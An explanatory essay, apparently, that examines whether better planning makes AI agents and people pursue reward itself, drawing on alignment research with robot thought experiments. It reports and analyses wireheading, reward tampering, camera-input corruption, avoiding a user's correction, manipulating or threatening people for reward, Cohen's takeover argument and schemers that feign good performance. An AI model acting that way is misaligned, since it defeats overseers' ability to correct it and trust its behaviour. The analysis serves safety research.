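# Does better planning make an agent optimise reward more strictly? Approximation, salience and imagined outcomes in people and machines

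## The claim that a more rational agent optimises reward more strictly

Reinforcement learning trains a machine using a number called the reward. After the machine acts, it receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that it tends to repeat whatever brought high rewards. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals and people learn. There is a long-running dispute about whether such training produces a learner that pursues reward itself or one that pursues the things it was rewarded for, such as food, company or winning a game. The answer matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because a system that pursues reward itself has a reason to tamper with the reward instead of doing the work.

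In 2024 a user of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, asked "When is reward ever the optimization target?" and hoped for proofs or, failing that, experiments. The question arose from a debate over Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Seth Herd, whose cognitive neuroscience research had centred on dopamine, a brain chemical that helps drive learning, disagreed with the essay about capable agents. He wrote that people do optimise for reward, but badly. They estimate total future reward by imagining a few salient outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding each would be. He concluded that a more rational and capable person should optimise for future reward more strictly, and so should any AI system that plans and has a decent way of making decisions. Herd expects the powerful systems that worry safety researchers to optimise for reward more strictly than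 people do, unless their builders take great care to prevent it.

### Reward, return and planning

A reward is a single number that an agent receives after an action. A designer who wants a robot to collect empty cans might have the bin send the robot one point per can. The number contains no instructions, so the robot has to learn by trial and error which actions earn points.

People have no such bin, so for them "reward" means whatever brain signal plays the same part, and theorists have not settled what that is. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on this signal. It should be simple enough to be innate, since it has to drive learning, but it should also be something a person could be trying to achieve. Herd's claim about people needs one signal that meets both demands.

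An agent that looks past the next moment needs a total. The standard total is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 has two plans. Plan A brings rewards of 2, 0 and 10 over three steps, so its return is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. Plan B brings 5, 5 and 0, for a return of 5 + 4.5 + 0 = 9.5, so the agent prefers A. A less patient agent, with a $\gamma$ of 0.5, calculates returns of 4.5 for A and 7.5 for B, and prefers B.

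Most futures are uncertain, so an agent should compare plans by expected return, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. If the 10 at the end of plan A arrives only four times in five, it counts as 8, so A's expected return drops to 2 + 0.81 × 8 = 8.48 and B is better even for the patient agent. An agent that pictures the big prize and forgets the chance of missing it will still value A at 10.1. Its approximation error is 1.62, which is enough to make it choose A over B. Psychologists call such a prize salient, meaning that it draws attention or comes to mind to a degree unrelated to its probability.

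Hardly any agent can follow every plan to its end. Many reinforcement learning methods therefore train a value function, a learned estimate of the return expected from a state, an action or a plan. A chess program with a good value function can score a position without playing out the game. A world model instead predicts the consequences of actions that the agent has not taken.

A commuter hears on the radio that a bridge on her usual route has closed. If her choice is model-free, she goes by habit or by how well each route has served her before, so she drives to the bridge anyway and changes her route only after a few bad mornings. If her choice is model-based, she works out where each road would lead today and changes her route before losing any time. This comparison of imagined courses of action before acting is called planning.

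### Herd's argument, premise by premise

Herd starts from a puzzle about people. They plan when a decision matters, presumably with elaborate world models, yet they seem to pursue what has rewarded them in the past, such as keeping their families safe, rather than reward itself. Some give up their lives for others, and most say they would refuse the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies a simulated life of ideal experiences.

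Herd explains the puzzle as a miscalculation. Someone who considers entering the machine imagines the family left behind. That image is vivid and carries a strongly negative reward prediction, so it outweighs all the pleasant years inside when the person roughly averages a handful of imagined outcomes. He expects that the more sophisticated hedonists would get in.

Set out as premises, the argument is:

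1. People make their important decisions in a model-based way, and so will any capable AI system: they predict what an action would lead to before they take it.
2. They choose among imagined plans by the future reward that they predict for each.
3. Where people turn reward down, the cause is approximation error. They imagined only a few outcomes, the salient ones, and averaged them roughly.
4. Greater ability shrinks that error.

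From these it follows that an abler agent optimises reward more strictly.

For the account of decision-making behind this, Herd refers to a computer model of the brain from *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2019). The model simulates the loops between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. One area of cortex proposes a single plan. Other areas can then predict the plan's outcome, an optional step that takes extra time. The basal ganglia accept or reject the plan based on how much reward followed in similar cases, and after a rejection the cortex proposes another. After the model acts, another component compares the outcome with its own prediction and sends out a dopamine signal that trains both the part that proposes plans and the part that accepts or rejects them.

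When Herd and colleagues removed the predicting step, their model decided faster and could still handle simple tasks, but it did poorly on the full task, where the right plan depended on both the situation and a changing goal. This fits the premise that important and unfamiliar decisions call for prediction, but only as a matter of degree, because the researchers describe a continuum from habit to prediction and reject a division into two separate systems. A person may predict one step of a plan and do the rest out of habit.

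Another of their simulations casts doubt on the inference from better prediction to stricter pursuit of reward. The researchers trained the accept-or-reject part of the model on a stock of good and bad outcomes, as if it had heard about other people's experiences. One version got mostly bad outcomes and another mostly good ones. They then switched learning off and tested both on risky choices. The version trained on mostly bad outcomes chose a bad plan 8.1% of the time, and the other did so 50.3% of the time. A more accurate forecast would probably not have helped the second version, because the fault lay in how it evaluated the forecast. The simulations also do not settle the role of salience. In the main task, each plan leads to exactly one outcome in a given situation, so there is nothing to average, and the task could not test the idea of a rough average over salient outcomes.

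The claim depends mostly on the premise that planners choose by predicted reward. If a planner instead scored its imagined futures by how well the family is doing, better prediction and addition would make it look after the family more effectively and turn down the experience machine with more confidence. The essayist Gwern Branwen, a critic of Turner's essay, grants that a model-based algorithm can learn something that does not optimise reward. Later in the thread, Herd said that agents will optimise for reward if they choose actions by the highest estimated sum of future rewards and are smart enough to estimate that sum fairly accurately. That is close to true by definition, and it leaves open which agents meet the condition.

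The appeal to approximation error is incomplete, because a rough average can err in either direction. A man who pictures tonight's high and forgets next month's debts overestimates the reward of a drug, and a more accurate estimate would steer him away from it. So even if every premise holds, a more capable person need not look more like a hedonist. There is also a risk that salience explains too much. It could explain a woman's refusal of the experience machine by saying that she vividly pictured her grieving relatives, but it could equally explain her acceptance by saying that she vividly pictured the pleasures. The explanation is informative only if someone measures what came to mind separately from the choice.

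Herd's remarks on wireheading, which means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what it was meant to reward, fit poorly with the rest of his argument. He says that whether to wirehead is almost the same question as whether to enter the experience machine. He writes that an AI system that wanted to wirehead would first have to plan extensively to keep its supply of reward running, and that its other motivations would come into play as it planned, including human well-being if it cares about that. A large and reliable supply of reward ought to outweigh those motivations unless they count as more than further sources of predicted reward, in which case the system does not choose by predicted reward alone. Herd added later that he had not thought enough about wireheading to be confident of his answer.

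### Three senses of "more strictly"

The phrase "optimises reward more strictly" can mean at least three things:

1. First sense: the agent obtains more reward.
2. Second sense: the agent estimates total expected reward with less error, and chooses by that estimate.
3. Third sense: the agent prefers reward to the rewarded thing when the two come apart.

Turner's essay calls an agent that fits the third description a "reward optimizer". If such an agent were rewarded for eating pizza, it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. The definition concerns what the agent chooses, and Turner adds that the agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for it.

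If the can-collecting robot gets a better map of the building, it might bring in 60 cans a day for 60 points, up from 40 cans for 40 points. It obtains more reward, so it has become stricter in the first sense. Then an engineer leaves a panel open, and the robot's world model correctly predicts that a short circuit behind it would register 500 points a day with the bin empty. The robot goes on collecting cans because it scores imagined futures by the number of cans in the bin. It still prefers the rewarded thing to the reward, even though the better map has earned it more reward. No test of its behaviour could have revealed this before the panel was opened, because a robot that scored futures by points would have acted the same way.

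Better estimates need not bring more reward either. Suppose two routes are really worth 10 and 8 points, and the robot, using its old map, valued them at 15 and 9. With the new map it values them at 10.2 and 8.1. Its estimates are much more accurate, but it still takes the first route and earns 10 points. Conversely, a robot that runs on habit can earn close to the maximum in a building where nothing changes, without estimating the return of any plan.

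Accurate estimation of reward leads an agent to prefer reward over the rewarded thing only if the agent also chooses by that estimate. Suppose an agent chooses by expected reward among all its options, including the short circuit, and expects nobody to repair the panel. It will take the short circuit. Herd's argument needs people to choose in this way, because the mechanism he proposes, a rough total that ability would refine, is about estimation, while the behaviour he wants to explain, self-sacrifice and refusal of the machine, is about what people prefer when reward and the things they love conflict. Only the premise that people score plans by predicted reward connects the two. The can-collecting robot shows what happens when an agent doesn't score plans this way.

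### The reply: capable people who refuse reward

Lukas Gloor, who writes on moral philosophy, replied in the same thread that the effect, if it exists, cannot be very strong. Some very rational and capable people do the opposite of what Herd predicts when a decision directly sets reward against what they hold dearest. He also doubted that committed hedonists are especially sophisticated, since many do not seem to grasp that other clever people experience their own motives differently. A weak correlation would not make reward the target. Even if more intelligent people preferred classical music to K-pop, classical music would not be the target of musical taste, and a very smart K-pop fan would not be making a mistake.

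The reply draws on Gloor's earlier account of motivation in *The Life-Goals Framework* (2022). On this account, a person's mind contains many strategies for meeting needs, and a life goal begins as one of them. The strategy becomes a life goal when the person cares about its objective enough to separate success at it from the reasons for taking it up. From then on, meeting the person's needs and advancing the objective can require different actions, and the planning part of the mind identifies with the objective.

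Gloor argues against hedonism with the case of someone whose life goal is to have as many happy days as possible. It might be rational for this person to treat the next few decades merely as a means to improve their odds of a greatly extended life. Only their distant future self would enjoy the result, so the project would feel almost like working for someone else. To carry it out, they would have to keep the desire for short-term pleasure out of their long-term planning. Anyone who can do that is able to care about something besides their own pleasure, and may use that ability to pursue happy days or a different goal. On this view, better planning widens the range of goals a person can pursue.

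The reply is a stronger objection to the word "target" than to the tendency Herd described. He wrote that more capable people are more likely to optimise for reward, which allows for exceptions. He could also say that the whole range of human ability lies far below accurate estimation, so that even the cleverest people average over a few vivid imagined outcomes. But if no living person estimates well enough for the effect to appear, then human behaviour, which was the reason for proposing the mechanism, is hardly evidence for it.

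### What could test each premise

Herd acknowledged that his argument was not the empirically based answer the questioner had asked for. He thought the answer had to rest on theory, because some systems will optimise for reward and some won't. When pressed for evidence, he replied that he could think of no neuroscience that directly addresses whether reward is the optimisation target for people, and that he was not sure how anyone would test it. The premises of his argument are easier to test one at a time.

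Psychologists have studied whether people decide by prediction using games in which habit and prediction lead to different moves, so that a player's choices reveal the mix. *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly* (2026) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which 179 people played a variant of one such game, the two-step task. Behaviour in games of this type often reflects a mixture of the two strategies, which partly supports the premise that people decide by prediction but suggests that habit also plays a part. However, the stakes in these games are small, and Herd and colleagues argue that most laboratory tasks are well practised, while the premise concerns decisions that are important and new.

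To find out whether an agent chooses by predicted reward, a researcher has to separate reward from the thing rewarded. This is hard with people, whose reward nobody can read like a score, but easier with language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that as long as the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal. They therefore train two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implies that the grader favours a certain behaviour while the developers or users favour the opposite, and the other set reverses this. If each copy then sides with its supposed grader, beliefs about reward are influencing their choices. The method is directly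 relevant to the third sense, but Højmark and colleagues note that it does not distinguish a model that treats approval as an end from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

The claim that people refuse reward by mistake should be tested with experiments on imagination. Researchers can record which outcomes come to mind, make some of them more vivid, and see whether people's choices change. They can also tell people about the outcomes they missed. Someone who still refuses the machine after studying a complete and balanced list of its consequences for an hour is probably not refusing because of a sampling error.

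Surveys can show whether people who reason better choose reward more often, but as Gloor pointed out, a correlation could come from differences in taste, upbringing or philosophical reading. Planning programs allow a cleaner test of the effect of ability. An experimenter can improve a program's world model, or let it search further ahead, without changing how it scores futures. The experimenter can then check separately how much reward the program collects, how accurate its estimates are, and what it does when somebody leaves the panel open.

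## What a planning agent scores when it imagines a future

Herd's argument depends on planners choosing by predicted reward, but a planner can score its predictions in several ways. The scores agree on ordinary tasks and differ when the planner discovers a shortcut to reward.

### Three planners and a button

Suppose a cleaning robot's owner rewards it by remote control. Each time the robot puts a bag of trash in the bin, the owner taps a button and the robot's reward register records 10 points. One day the owner leaves a spare remote on the table. With one minute left, the robot can either bin one more bag or hold down the spare's button. Holding it down will record 100 points if the spare works and nothing if it doesn't. The robot first assigns a 5% probability to the spare working, and this rises to 100% as its world model improves.

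A signal planner predicts how many points its register will record after each action and takes the action with the highest predicted score. Binning scores 10. Pressing scores 100 times the credence, which starts at 5%, so pressing initially scores 5 and the robot bins the bag. The two options tie at a credence of 10%, and above that the robot presses.

A state planner predicts what the room will look like and scores that prediction with its present reward function, the rule that assigns points to states of the world. The rule gives 10 for a newly binned bag. Pressing the button leaves the bag on the floor, so pressing scores 0. The calculation doesn't include the register's reading, so this robot, like the can-collecting robot with the open panel, keeps working even when it is certain that the shortcut would raise that reading.

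A value planner also predicts what will happen, but it scores the prediction with a value function that it learned from experience, and it has no experience of pressing. Imagine that its value function gives a weight of $a$ to each binned bag and a weight of $b$ to each point on the register:

$$V = a \times \text{bags} + b \times \text{points}$$

In training, every bag came with 10 points, so the robot could learn only that $a + 10b = 10$. Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0$ the robot acts like a state planner, and with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ it acts like a signal planner. With $a = 5$ and $b = 0.5$ it values a working button at 50, so it switches to pressing the button when its credence that the button works reaches 20%.

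| Credence that the button works | Score of binning (all planners) | Pressing: signal planner | Pressing: state planner | Pressing: value planner with $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

At a credence of 5%, every robot bins the bag. With the better world model, the signal planner presses the button instead. The model did not change that robot's preferences, since it would have pressed at 5% too if the button had yielded 300. Better prediction doesn't always favour the button, either. A signal planner that had wrongly trusted a broken remote would go back to binning once it learned the remote was broken.

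The difference between the signal planner and the state planner is easy to write down. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, did so for an agent that acts once. They gave the value of an action $a$ as

$$V^{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r \qquad\text{or}\qquad V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

Here $B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's probability of reaching state $s$ after action $a$, $B(r \mid s)$ is its probability of then observing reward $r$, and $u(s)$ is the utility of the state. Both agents need a good $B(s \mid a)$, so both benefit from a better world model, but $r$ appears only in the formula on the left. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with chess. The reward-maximising agent would try to make its sensors report the highest reward, while the utility-maximising agent would try to reach a winning position on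 the board. They add that the same difference arises in the debate about Nozick's experience machine, which the reward maximiser would enter and the utility maximiser would refuse.

### Planners that predict the reward signal

The purest signal planner is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real machine could carry out the calculation. Hibbard (2014) reports in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Hutter discussed in 2005 how AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from people, might raise that reward by manipulating or threatening them. Herd's conclusion is true of AIXI almost by definition. The more closely an agent approximates AIXI, the better it estimates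 expected reward, and it will skip the task whenever it expects more reward from doing so.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the worry to advanced agents that learn their goal from what they observe. Its thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. In an interview about the work, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains how a designer might point a camera at the box, run the image through software that reads the number, and feed the result to the agent as its reward.

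The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. Reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes an experiment the agent can run to find out which is right. The agent slips a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees. No experiment could lead the agent to the goal the designer intended, because the only reward it can observe is the reward it receives, and so no observation can refute the hypothesis that receiving reward is the goal.

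Cohen restated the assumptions behind the argument in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at coming up with hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical delivery of reward.
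4. Testing that hypothesis costs little, whichever hypothesis is true.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can usually beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would interfere with the camera, and the other two are about whether people could stop it from taking control. Cohen concedes that the third can fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards can adopt the very simple theory that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward. The rival theory has to describe the Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that records who won, so the agent might dismiss it without testing it. But Cohen expects most economically useful agents to model the real world, often starting from a world model pre-trained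 by someone else, and then the rival theory is hardly more complicated than the intended one. The fourth assumption is doubtful for a short-sighted agent, because even an hour of experiments would take up a large part of the future it cares about.

Builders could also make the button worthless to the agent. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proposes an agent that gathers reward at least as well as a human mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. Given a formal assumption about its world model, the agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward. It is still a signal planner, but it has no reason to try to influence the outside world because it correctly expects no reward from doing so.

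The argument about the box is strong for signal planners, which already plan to maximise whatever the reward turns out to measure, and it supports Herd's conclusion about them. A critic can accept the whole argument and still doubt that training produces such agents.

### Planners that judge with their present reward function

Alignment researchers call a planner an observation-utility agent if it applies its own utility function to the futures it predicts, rather than predicting the reward signal it would get there. The cleaning robot that ignored its register is an example. Tom Everitt and his colleagues have studied how such agents behave when their actions can change the reward function.

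Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ stand for the settings of the reward function at that time. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent making a decision at time $k$ tries to maximise the first of these sums, and a "current reward function" agent tries to maximise the second:

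$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The formulas for the ordinary agent and the current reward function agent differ only in a subscript. The ordinary agent scores each future state by the settings that will be in force when it gets there, so it can gain by changing them. The current reward function agent scores the whole future by today's settings, which are already fixed when it acts.

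Everitt and colleagues analyse a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out giving +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent walks over a tile that represents the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two more tiles flip the rewards between −1 and +1 whenever the agent stands on them.

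An ordinary agent does best by setting both payments to +1 and collecting everything. A current reward function agent gains nothing from doing this, and its behaviour depends on how it predicts its own future choices. If it predicts that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current aims would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the payment tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as the designer wanted.

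The rock gatherer leaves the payment tiles alone, but it does the wrong job and avoids the user's correction. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such corrections as a form of reward tampering too. Someone who watched the agent turn down an easy reward might wrongly conclude that it was well designed.

An earlier mathematical paper, Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), considers an agent that uses its current utility function to decide whether to rewrite that function. Hibbard proves that the agent will not choose to rewrite it. Intuitively, a robot that cares about trash expects to bin less of it after making itself care about the register instead.

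These results bear on Herd's inference that a more capable agent will optimise reward more strictly. Everitt and colleagues say their design principles keep working against reward tampering however capable the agent becomes. A current reward function agent with an excellent world model would know exactly how to change its reward function but would have no reason to, although one that foresees its own changes of aim may still try to stop other people from changing it. The guarantee requires that the settings of the reward function don't affect the world in other ways, and that rewards depend on states of the world and not on the settings themselves. If the agent foresees its own changes of aim, the settings must also carry no information about what will happen next. Real situations can break these conditions. For example, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it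 will cooperate.

Cohen objects that the agent could leave the reward function alone and corrupt its input. For example, a robot that applies its rule to its camera image could tape a photograph of a full bin over the lens. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and propose a solution, but Cohen replies that their solution requires the agent to know its environment in advance, and nobody can write a perfect model of the real world by hand. He therefore expects a current reward function agent to seize control of its own observations. This objection is serious for agents that score what they expect to see, but weaker for an agent that scores what it believes about the room, since that agent knows about the photograph.

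Such an agent is hard to build because, as Everitt and Hutter point out, somebody has to specify its utility function. The function may have to capture a concept as vague as making people happy, and it has to work with the agent's own internal description of the world. If that description is in a neural network, the designer may not know how to refer to a bag of trash in it. So most designers let the agent learn how to score its predictions.

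### Planners that consult a learned value function

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain as a model for future AI, thinks powerful AI will probably use a learned value function to score the futures it imagines. An agent might have a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope. Byrnes can't imagine a hand-written reward function that could score such an idea before anyone has tried it, but a learned value function could. Game-playing programs already do something similar. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a trained network to score most of the positions it reaches, because the real reward arrives only when the game ends.

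In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes splits a planning agent into a planner, which has desires, understands the world and can think ahead, and a simple learning rule that edits those desires. If the planner valued an outcome at 10 and the actual reward is −5, the rule makes that outcome less desirable. The rule doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it relies on crude shortcuts, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time.

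Reward edits the value function only after it arrives, so the agent judges a plan to press the button using a value function that the button has not yet changed. Byrnes uses himself as an example. He has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would cause very intense feelings, yet he feels more or less neutral when he imagines taking it. Knowing how cocaine affects the brain has not made it attractive to him, and people do not get addicted by reading about it.

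Byrnes's example directly challenges Herd's use of approximation error. The agent's world model correctly predicts that the working button will give 100 points, but its value function scores the button at 0, and in this design only experienced reward changes that score. Herd could reply that a value function is by definition an estimate of future reward, so the 0 is an error of 100 points that a more capable agent would correct. But greater ability would produce stricter pursuit of reward only if it included some way to adjust the value function to match rewards that the agent has predicted but never received.

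Some designs do include a separate model that predicts the reward at each step. Byrnes mentions MuZero, another DeepMind program, which learns one alongside a value function. If a planner adds up predicted rewards, and its reward model can use the knowledge that the register is about to read 100, then it will behave like a signal planner the first time it sees the remote. If the reward model has only learned that binned bags bring points, it may predict no reward for pressing the button, though the agent would be called "model-based" in either case.

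Byrnes distinguishes two strengths of desire for reward. An agent with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, other things being equal. An agent with a strong wireheading drive wants more reward and cares about nothing else. In the value function for the cleaning robot, a strong drive corresponds to $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, and a weak drive to any mixture of the two weights. He lists some conditions that affect which drive develops:

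- Timing matters because the learning rule may give most of the credit to whatever came just before the surprise. The reward signal itself arrives too late to get much.
- Whatever predicts reward first tends to keep the credit. A child learns that candy is good. Years later she learns that candy causes certain signals in her brain, but by then the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so there is no surprise left to make the signals attractive. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers".
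- The learning rule may have a built-in bias towards simple sights and tastes over abstract ideas, and "my reward signal" is an abstract idea.

The robot illustrates the point about candy. If it learned about trash before it knew it had a register, $a$ had already reached 10, so every prediction was correct and $b$ stayed at zero. A robot that could see its register from the first day might divide the credit differently between $a$ and $b$.

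Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone has a weak drive for reward and almost nobody has a strong one, if wanting to feel good counts as wanting reward. He isn't sure it does. Turner makes a similar concession in a note to his essay. He thinks most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

Herd is partly right about agents with a weak drive for reward. A robot with $b = 0.05$ will not press for 100 points even when it is certain that the button works, since those points are worth only 5 to it. If the button gave 1,000 points, pressing would be worth 50, and the robot would switch as soon as its credence passed 20%. So for agents that care a little about reward, better knowledge of a large enough shortcut can change the decision. How often this would happen depends on how value grows with reward. The calculation assumes that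 it grows in proportion. If it levelled off instead, the robot would turn down larger rewards.

One critic of Byrnes argued in a LessWrong discussion that this kind of agent values the real button only within a narrow range of intelligence. A stupid agent will be happy with a video of the button being pressed. A slightly cleverer one will care about the real button, and an even cleverer one will notice the wire behind it, which leads to its own reward circuit. On this view, people avoid the last step because evolution gave them an attachment to the real world, which a machine trained only on reward would lack. Byrnes answered that an agent can know all about the wire and still think that pressing the actual button is the best thing in the world. Cutting into the wall to reach the wire would destroy what it loves and turn it into something that no longer cared. The agent's preference for the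 button comes from what it values, so learning more facts won't remove it.

He does accept that wireheading is hard to stop once an agent has tried it, because a single press of the button updates the value function and makes the next press more attractive. A value planner is therefore safest if it understands the button before touching it, and most at risk if it explores at random. Better foresight could make it less likely to end up pursuing reward.

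### Which planner training produces

A designer can write any of these scoring rules into a program. But many AI systems are one large network that no one has divided into a world model and a scoring rule. If such a network plans at all, training determined what it scores.

Turner's essay is mainly about model-free policy gradient methods, which make a network more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. He argues that reward changes the network without necessarily becoming something the network wants. When a robot in training puts trash away, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to that, and those were probably about trash. Later the robot may learn that pressing a button causes the reward. By then training has shaped its thinking around trash, so it has no more reason to want to press the button than to want any other change to its habits. If it thinks ahead, it will see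 that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the trash where it is.

Turner replies to two standard objections. The first is that certain algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner answers that the proofs require conditions no real agent meets, such as trying every action in every situation. If the theorems applied to people, anybody would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. The second objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner says the same argument would imply that animals care about genetic fitness because evolution selected for it, and they don't. Training that rewards a robot for reaching the only red object in a room selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

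In a note on planners, Turner says that AIXI would probably optimise reward, but he doesn't expect this of a program that, like AlphaZero, searches through possible moves and scores them with a neural network. He suggests that the key factor is probably the share of the computation that comes from search at the moment of decision. That share can't be the only factor, because the state planner could spend all its computing power on search and still never press the button. More search only finds better ways to raise whatever score the search uses. The share matters if the search scores predicted reward, since relying more on search then makes trained habits less likely to interfere with optimising reward.

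Turner has also weakened one part of his case. In 2022 he thought an agent early in training was unlikely to have thoughts like "if I put the trash away, I will get reward". He compared this to an agent in a blue room thinking "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue". In 2025 he added that he had not understood how pretraining would change this. A language model learns to predict huge amounts of human text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can already think about graders and rewards when the first reward arrives. Training may then reinforce those thoughts, and Turner now says this may well happen when people train language models on human feedback. He still regards this as an empirical question. However, the comparison with the blue wall is much weaker for language models, because their training text contains far more about tests and how to pass them than about the colour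 of walls.

Cohen makes another argument against Turner's position, using the example of an agent that is repeatedly put into unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, test ideas about where the reward comes from, and then act on the best idea. Cohen sees no difference between this and deliberately optimising reward. He argues that an agent that has found the strategy useful in new games would consider it elsewhere too, and find that it worked there. He also dismisses the evidence from people. He attributes their indifference to dopamine to the many desires they are born with. Those desires mean that people are not pure reinforcement learners, so in his view their indifference shows little about machines that are.

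The games show that some tasks require an agent to reason about reward, but it is less clear that the agent would go on to prefer reward to success. A person at an unfamiliar arcade machine watches the score to find out what the game is about, but she may have no interest in opening the cabinet to change the number. Cohen's argument also requires that an agent apply the strategy where it already knows what success looks like. He gives a reason to expect this, but the reason is weaker when training never rewarded the agent for going beyond success.

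Gwern gives a small example in which model-free training produces a network that tracks reward. In a two-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses between a left and a right lever, and only one of them tends to give a reward. Gwern first imagines a simple network that receives no input. If the left lever is the rewarding one during training, the network learns to choose left. If the experimenter then stops training and switches the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left forever.

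The other network has a memory and receives the history of its rewards as input. The same model-free algorithm trains it through many swaps. The experimenter then freezes the network's weights, which stops ordinary learning, and swaps the levers again. The network chooses the old lever perhaps five more times, gets no reward, and abruptly switches. It acts as if it were calculating the probability that a swap has happened. Suppose that the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 1,000. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so four failures raise the odds to 256 to 1,000, and a fifth raises them to 1,024 to 1,000, just enough to make switching worthwhile.

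The example refutes the idea that a model-free training method can only produce a model-free agent. Gwern concludes that the trained network has become a planner whose target is reward, even though its training algorithm has no model of an environment. But the bandit contains nothing except reward, with no counterpart to the trash, so the experiment can't show whether the network would prefer reward to the thing it was rewarded for. Gwern also notes that once the network has learned the task, a few lines of code could replace it by keeping the last choice while recent rewards are high enough and switching otherwise. That rule would respond to the swap in much the same way without planning. The network obtains more reward than its simpler rival and may estimate reward more accurately, but its behaviour doesn't show what it would do with a reward button.

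Alex Mallen's behavioural selection model, published in 2025, can be used to compare such possibilities. Mallen's premise is that training favours whatever motives cause the behaviour it reinforces. A motive need not match the designer's intention, or even concern reward, as long as it produces that behaviour during training. Several kinds of system meet that condition. A reward seeker performs well because it wants the reward. A schemer has a different long-term goal, and performs well so that training will leave it intact and in a position to achieve that goal. A third system might have a patchwork of habits and narrower aims, such as a liking for tidy rooms, that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

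If the cleaning robot never finds a spare remote in training, each of these systems bins the trash and earns the same reward. Training therefore favours none of them, and the outcome depends on which motives are easiest for the network to learn and which it had before training started. Turner's argument about trash and his later remark about pretraining are both claims about that starting point. If a working remote is lying around during training, pressing it earns ten times as much reward as binning trash, so training favours systems that press it. Reward seekers will press it, and schemers may too, because they need the reward to survive selection. For the same reason, cheating on a scored task does not show which motive a language model has.

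The best defence of Turner's view is that training can only reinforce what a system does. A robot that cares about trash and understands the remote may never press the button, and so never receive the 100 points that could change what it cares about. Whether this protection holds depends on how much the robot explores before it understands what the button does, and on whether its earlier training had already made reward attractive.

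## How errors in the model and in the sum limit the reward obtained

Suppose that training has produced a signal planner, an agent that scores each imagined future by the reward it predicts there. Its aim is then fixed, and a better world model or a search that looks further ahead usually brings it more reward. Chess programs, for example, tend to play better the deeper they search. But computer scientists have found conditions in which a planner gets less reward after looking further ahead or comparing more plans.

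### Small errors in the model add up

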